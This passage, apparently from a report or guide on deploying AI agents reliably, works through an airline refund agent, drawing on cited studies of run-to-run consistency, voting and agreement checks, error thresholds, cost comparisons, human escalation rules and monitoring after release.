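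For refunds, ordinary code can check the booking date, flight status and ticket class, calculate the amount and send it to the original card. A model reads the customer's message and judges whether her illness falls within the insurance terms. Its judgement can still vary between runs, but the model can't change the amount or skip a check. The agent plans its own steps only for requests outside this procedure, such as the booking shared by five people.

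Qiu and colleagues tested whether enforcing the rules in code makes a difference. They put the rules from their program into the prompts of three rival systems and ran all four on 100 trip-planning tasks. Their program scored 37.2, and the best rival scored 24.5. It is plausible that the program did better, but the scores don't fit the measure the paper describes, which would have given the program about 71 on the full set of tasks. The program also broke more of the travellers' own requirements, such as a budget, than the best rival did (336 against 265), because its code didn't check them.

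The benefit shrank when the agent had to discover something. In a simulated science laboratory, the program solved 17 of 30 tasks and an ordinary agent solved 13. Neither could do experiments whose steps nobody could specify in advance, such as those on plant genetics.

An agent's consistency score can rise without its actions becoming more consistent. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) forced two small models to follow a fixed order of tools on two tasks, then measured how many of 100 runs left identical records. The share rose in one of the four combinations of model and task, fell in two and barely changed in the fourth. Once the software also checked each plan against a fixed format, the share rose to between 98% and 100%. But the tools and results had hardly varied to begin with. The records had differed in the wording of the plan, such as "load_document"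 or "Load Document", and the new software recorded a standard version instead of the model's own words.

Mixed designs also add the step of deciding whether a request is routine. If a language model decides, borderline requests may go to the script on one run and to the agent on the next. It is safer to have code check facts, such as whether there is one passenger, one card payment and no earlier changes, and to treat the request as unfamiliar if any check fails.

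### Restarts, votes and agreement

Restarting a failed run makes outcomes more dependable while leaving the agent free to choose its own path, so it shouldn't reduce success on unfamiliar tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that allowing up to three attempts, with notes on what had gone wrong, raised an agent's success rate from 91.0% to 95.5% on 134 simulated household tasks. Knowing when to restart is difficult because the airline has no answer key for live requests. Lee estimated an 8.8-point gain from restarting runs with unusual tool use, but that estimate comes from a statistical model.

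It can instead run each request several times and compare the results. Mehta used the repeated runs on HotpotQA to test two ways of doing this. One takes a majority vote of three runs, and the other answers only if all three agree.

| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
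| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Requiring agreement worked much better for three of the four models, but people would have to answer the 38% to 46% of questions without agreement. For every 100 questions, Claude would give about 8 wrong answers instead of 18 or 19, while Gemini would still give about 17.

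A made-up set of 100 refund requests shows the limits of both methods. The agent always decides 70 of them correctly, always makes the same mistake on 8, and is right half the time on the other 22. A single run gets 81 right on average. A majority vote of three runs also averages 81, because the majority is as likely to be wrong as right on the 22 uncertain requests. If the agent acts only when three runs agree, it handles 83.5 requests on average and gets 87% of them right. More runs would screen out nearly all the uncertain requests, but the 8 repeated mistakes would still pass, so accuracy on the requests it handles can't exceed 70 out of 78, or about 90%, however many runs the airline pays for.

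In Mehta's data, the agent took at most two different paths but still reached a wrong majority answer on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model. Agreement was least trustworthy on the hardest questions, where the majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of the 61 cases in which a model took consistent paths. Even allowing for marking errors, well over half the cases were real mistakes. An agreement check therefore protects less on unfamiliar requests, where the agent is more likely to lack the knowledge it needs.

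Agreement between runs is still a better warning of a wrong answer than the agent's own confidence. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run. A wrong answer got a lower rating than a right one 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Agreement between runs was lower for the wrong answer 65% to 74% of the time.

These were questions an agent could answer without changing anything. If the refund agent ran three times on a live booking, it might pay the customer three times. Or the first run might cancel the booking, and the other two might refuse the refund because the booking was already cancelled. The runs would then disagree because of the first run's action. Mehta notes that the statistical argument for agreement fails when runs share a database they can alter.

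The agent can instead work on three separate copies of the booking and propose an action in each. If all three proposals have the same decision, booking and amount, even if their wording differs, code carries out the action once. A network error could make the software try the payment again, so the payment system should give each request a unique number and reject a second payment with the same number.

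Conversations are harder to repeat because the airline can't ask a customer the same question three times. It can rerun the final decision from the saved conversation, but that won't show whether the agent would have asked different questions in another run.

An airline that controls its model's training could also reward consistency directly, as Abichandani and colleagues did, but this costs more, and the airline would have to repeat it when the model changes.

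### What organisations do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 development teams. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a workflow with a fixed structure. For example, one agent that helps doctors get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, but decides how to do each step.

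The teams also restricted what an agent could damage. Some allowed it only to read data and write a report, and others tested its changes in an isolated copy or required a person's approval. The study ran from April to November 2025, and teams may have changed these practices now that models are stronger. The study doesn't show that the restrictions made the agents succeed, because it included no comparable group of failed projects.

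Qiu and colleagues report results from such a design at Alibaba. Their program investigates crashes in an Android app and drafts a ticket for the team responsible. If it can't match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the case to a person instead of asking the model to guess. After they added this rule and a similar check on the suspected cause, the share of false tickets fell from about 30% to 8%.

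### Setting the thresholds

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake can do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person checks the work first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial, and raise them as it gains autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision.

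For the airline, this could mean:

| Work | Can someone undo a mistake? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for an employee | Yes, before it is sent | Use the agent if checking drafts is quicker than writing them |
| Move a customer to another flight | Usually, while seats remain | Let it act alone if errors are rare and customers can easily change back |
| Refund $240 to the original card | Sometimes, with effort | Let it act alone on routine requests, within fixed checks and a low error limit |
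| Refund several thousand dollars | Sometimes, but at high cost | Have an employee approve every case |

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on errors. Let h be the cost of having an employee handle a request, s the employee's error rate, r the cost of running the agent and L the average cost of a wrong decision. The agent is cheaper than the employee if its error rate is below

s + (h − r) / L.

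With an employee cost of $6, an employee error rate of 1%, an agent cost of $0.60 and a loss of $100 per wrong decision, the limit on the agent's error rate is 6.4%. The airline should usually set a lower limit, because the average loss can obscure rare disasters and customers wrongly refused a refund bear costs that don't appear in the airline's accounts.

Routine and unfamiliar requests need separate limits, because good results on common requests can hide bad results on rare ones in a single average. If the airline can show that fewer than 2% of the agent's routine refund decisions are wrong, it might let the agent handle those refunds alone. For unfamiliar requests, the agent only prepares a draft, and the airline tests whether this saves employees time. When the airline has seen enough requests of one new kind, it can test them separately and move them to the routine group.

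### One approval decision

Suppose the airline receives 10,000 refund requests a month, 8,000 routine and 2,000 unfamiliar, and is considering the mixed agent, one of the three invented examples. At the success rates given earlier, a single run of this agent succeeds on 96% of routine requests and 60% of unfamiliar ones. It fails on every run for 30% of the unfamiliar requests.

The airline's sorting code recognises 95% of the unfamiliar requests and passes them to employees. It also passes on 5% of the routine ones by mistake. One run costs $0.20, and the other costs are those above. For the agreement check, we assume the worst case, in which failed runs of the same request always make the same wrong decision.

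| Arrangement | Requests for employees | Wrong decisions a month | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees handle everything | 10,000 | 100 | $70,000 |
| Agent handles everything, one run each | 0 | 1,120 | $114,000 |
| Sorting, then one run | 2,300 | 367 | $52,000 |
| Sorting, then three runs that must agree | 2,862 | 110 | $33,000 |

Giving the agent everything is the worst choice, even though each run is cheap. Sorting alone would save $18,000 a month compared with using only employees, but more than three times as many customers would get a wrong decision. Adding the agreement check reduces mistakes to about the number employees make on their own, at less than half the cost.

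Of the 110 mistakes in the last row, employees make about 29 and the agent about 81. The agent's mistakes are about 1.1% of the decisions it makes alone, below the 2% limit. About 32 of the 81 come from the 100 unfamiliar requests that the sorting code missed. Using five runs instead of three would cut the agent's mistakes to about 38, but 30 of those would be repeated mistakes on unfamiliar requests, which more runs cannot catch. If the sorting code recognised only 80% of unfamiliar requests, the agent would make about 179 mistakes with three runs, and the airline should reject the arrangement.

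These figures assume that the airline knows the agent's true success rates. It can check those rates by running the whole arrangement on live requests for a few weeks while employees continue to make the real decisions. A second employee settles any case where the agent and the first employee disagree. If the agent makes 23 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.7% to 1.7%, which supports approval. Two mistakes in 200 would give a similar average, but the upper end of the interval would be 3.6%. The comparison misses cases where both make the same mistake, so someone should also recheck a sample of the cases where they agree.

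The airline can then approve the agent for routine refunds up to, say, $500. It passes a request to an employee when any of these is true:

- The request isn't on the routine list, or a fact needed to check this is missing.
- The three proposals differ in the decision, the booking or the amount.
- The refund is over $500.
- A tool still fails after two retries.
- The agent proposes to refuse the refund.

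The last rule takes some employee time, which the table doesn't include. It protects customers who would otherwise have to notice the mistake and argue about it. The employee should receive the proposals and the evidence behind them, not just the customer's message. Qiu and colleagues report that engineers using another Alibaba system, which diagnoses server failures, accepted about 60% of draft tickets unchanged and another 30% after a small edit.

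Code should separately check the amount of each charge or refund. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across the models they tested.

### Checks after release

A test before release measures one version of the agent at one time. To see whether the agent has changed since, the airline can replay a fixed set of requests every week on a restored copy of its database. Failures are stronger evidence of a change when the request succeeded reliably before release. If a request succeeded in all ten runs before release and now fails three times in a row, something has probably changed. If it succeeded in only six of the ten, three failures in a row will happen by chance about once in 16 weeks.

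Paths and costs can give an earlier warning. Suppose the average refund goes from six tool calls to eleven, but customers still get the right amount. One of the tools may have started returning errors that the agent is working around. A change in path may also be harmless, so it should prompt someone to read a few trajectories rather than shut the agent down.

Employees need to read a random sample of live decisions, including ones on which all three runs agreed, because the fixed set can't show that customers have started asking for new things. Complaints can't replace this sample, because customers seldom complain about being paid too much. A monthly sample of 300 would contain about three mistakes at an error rate of 1.1%, and about twelve at 4%. The airline should sample more heavily when it introduces a new fare or voucher. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a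 similar method. A language model scored its confidence in each answer, then experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random share of the rest.

An agent needs the full test again, with new unfamiliar requests, whenever its model, instructions or tools change. A better model doesn't necessarily make a better agent, because developers have fitted the instructions and checks to the old model. Pan and colleagues describe newer models breaking agents' workflows, which forced some developers to keep older models running alongside the new ones. Trooskens and colleagues warn that even programs written once by a model may need checking again when that model changes.

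The airline can give the new version 5% of routine requests at first and keep the old one ready. If the sampled error rate rises clearly above 2%, the agent goes back to writing drafts until the airline has found the cause.
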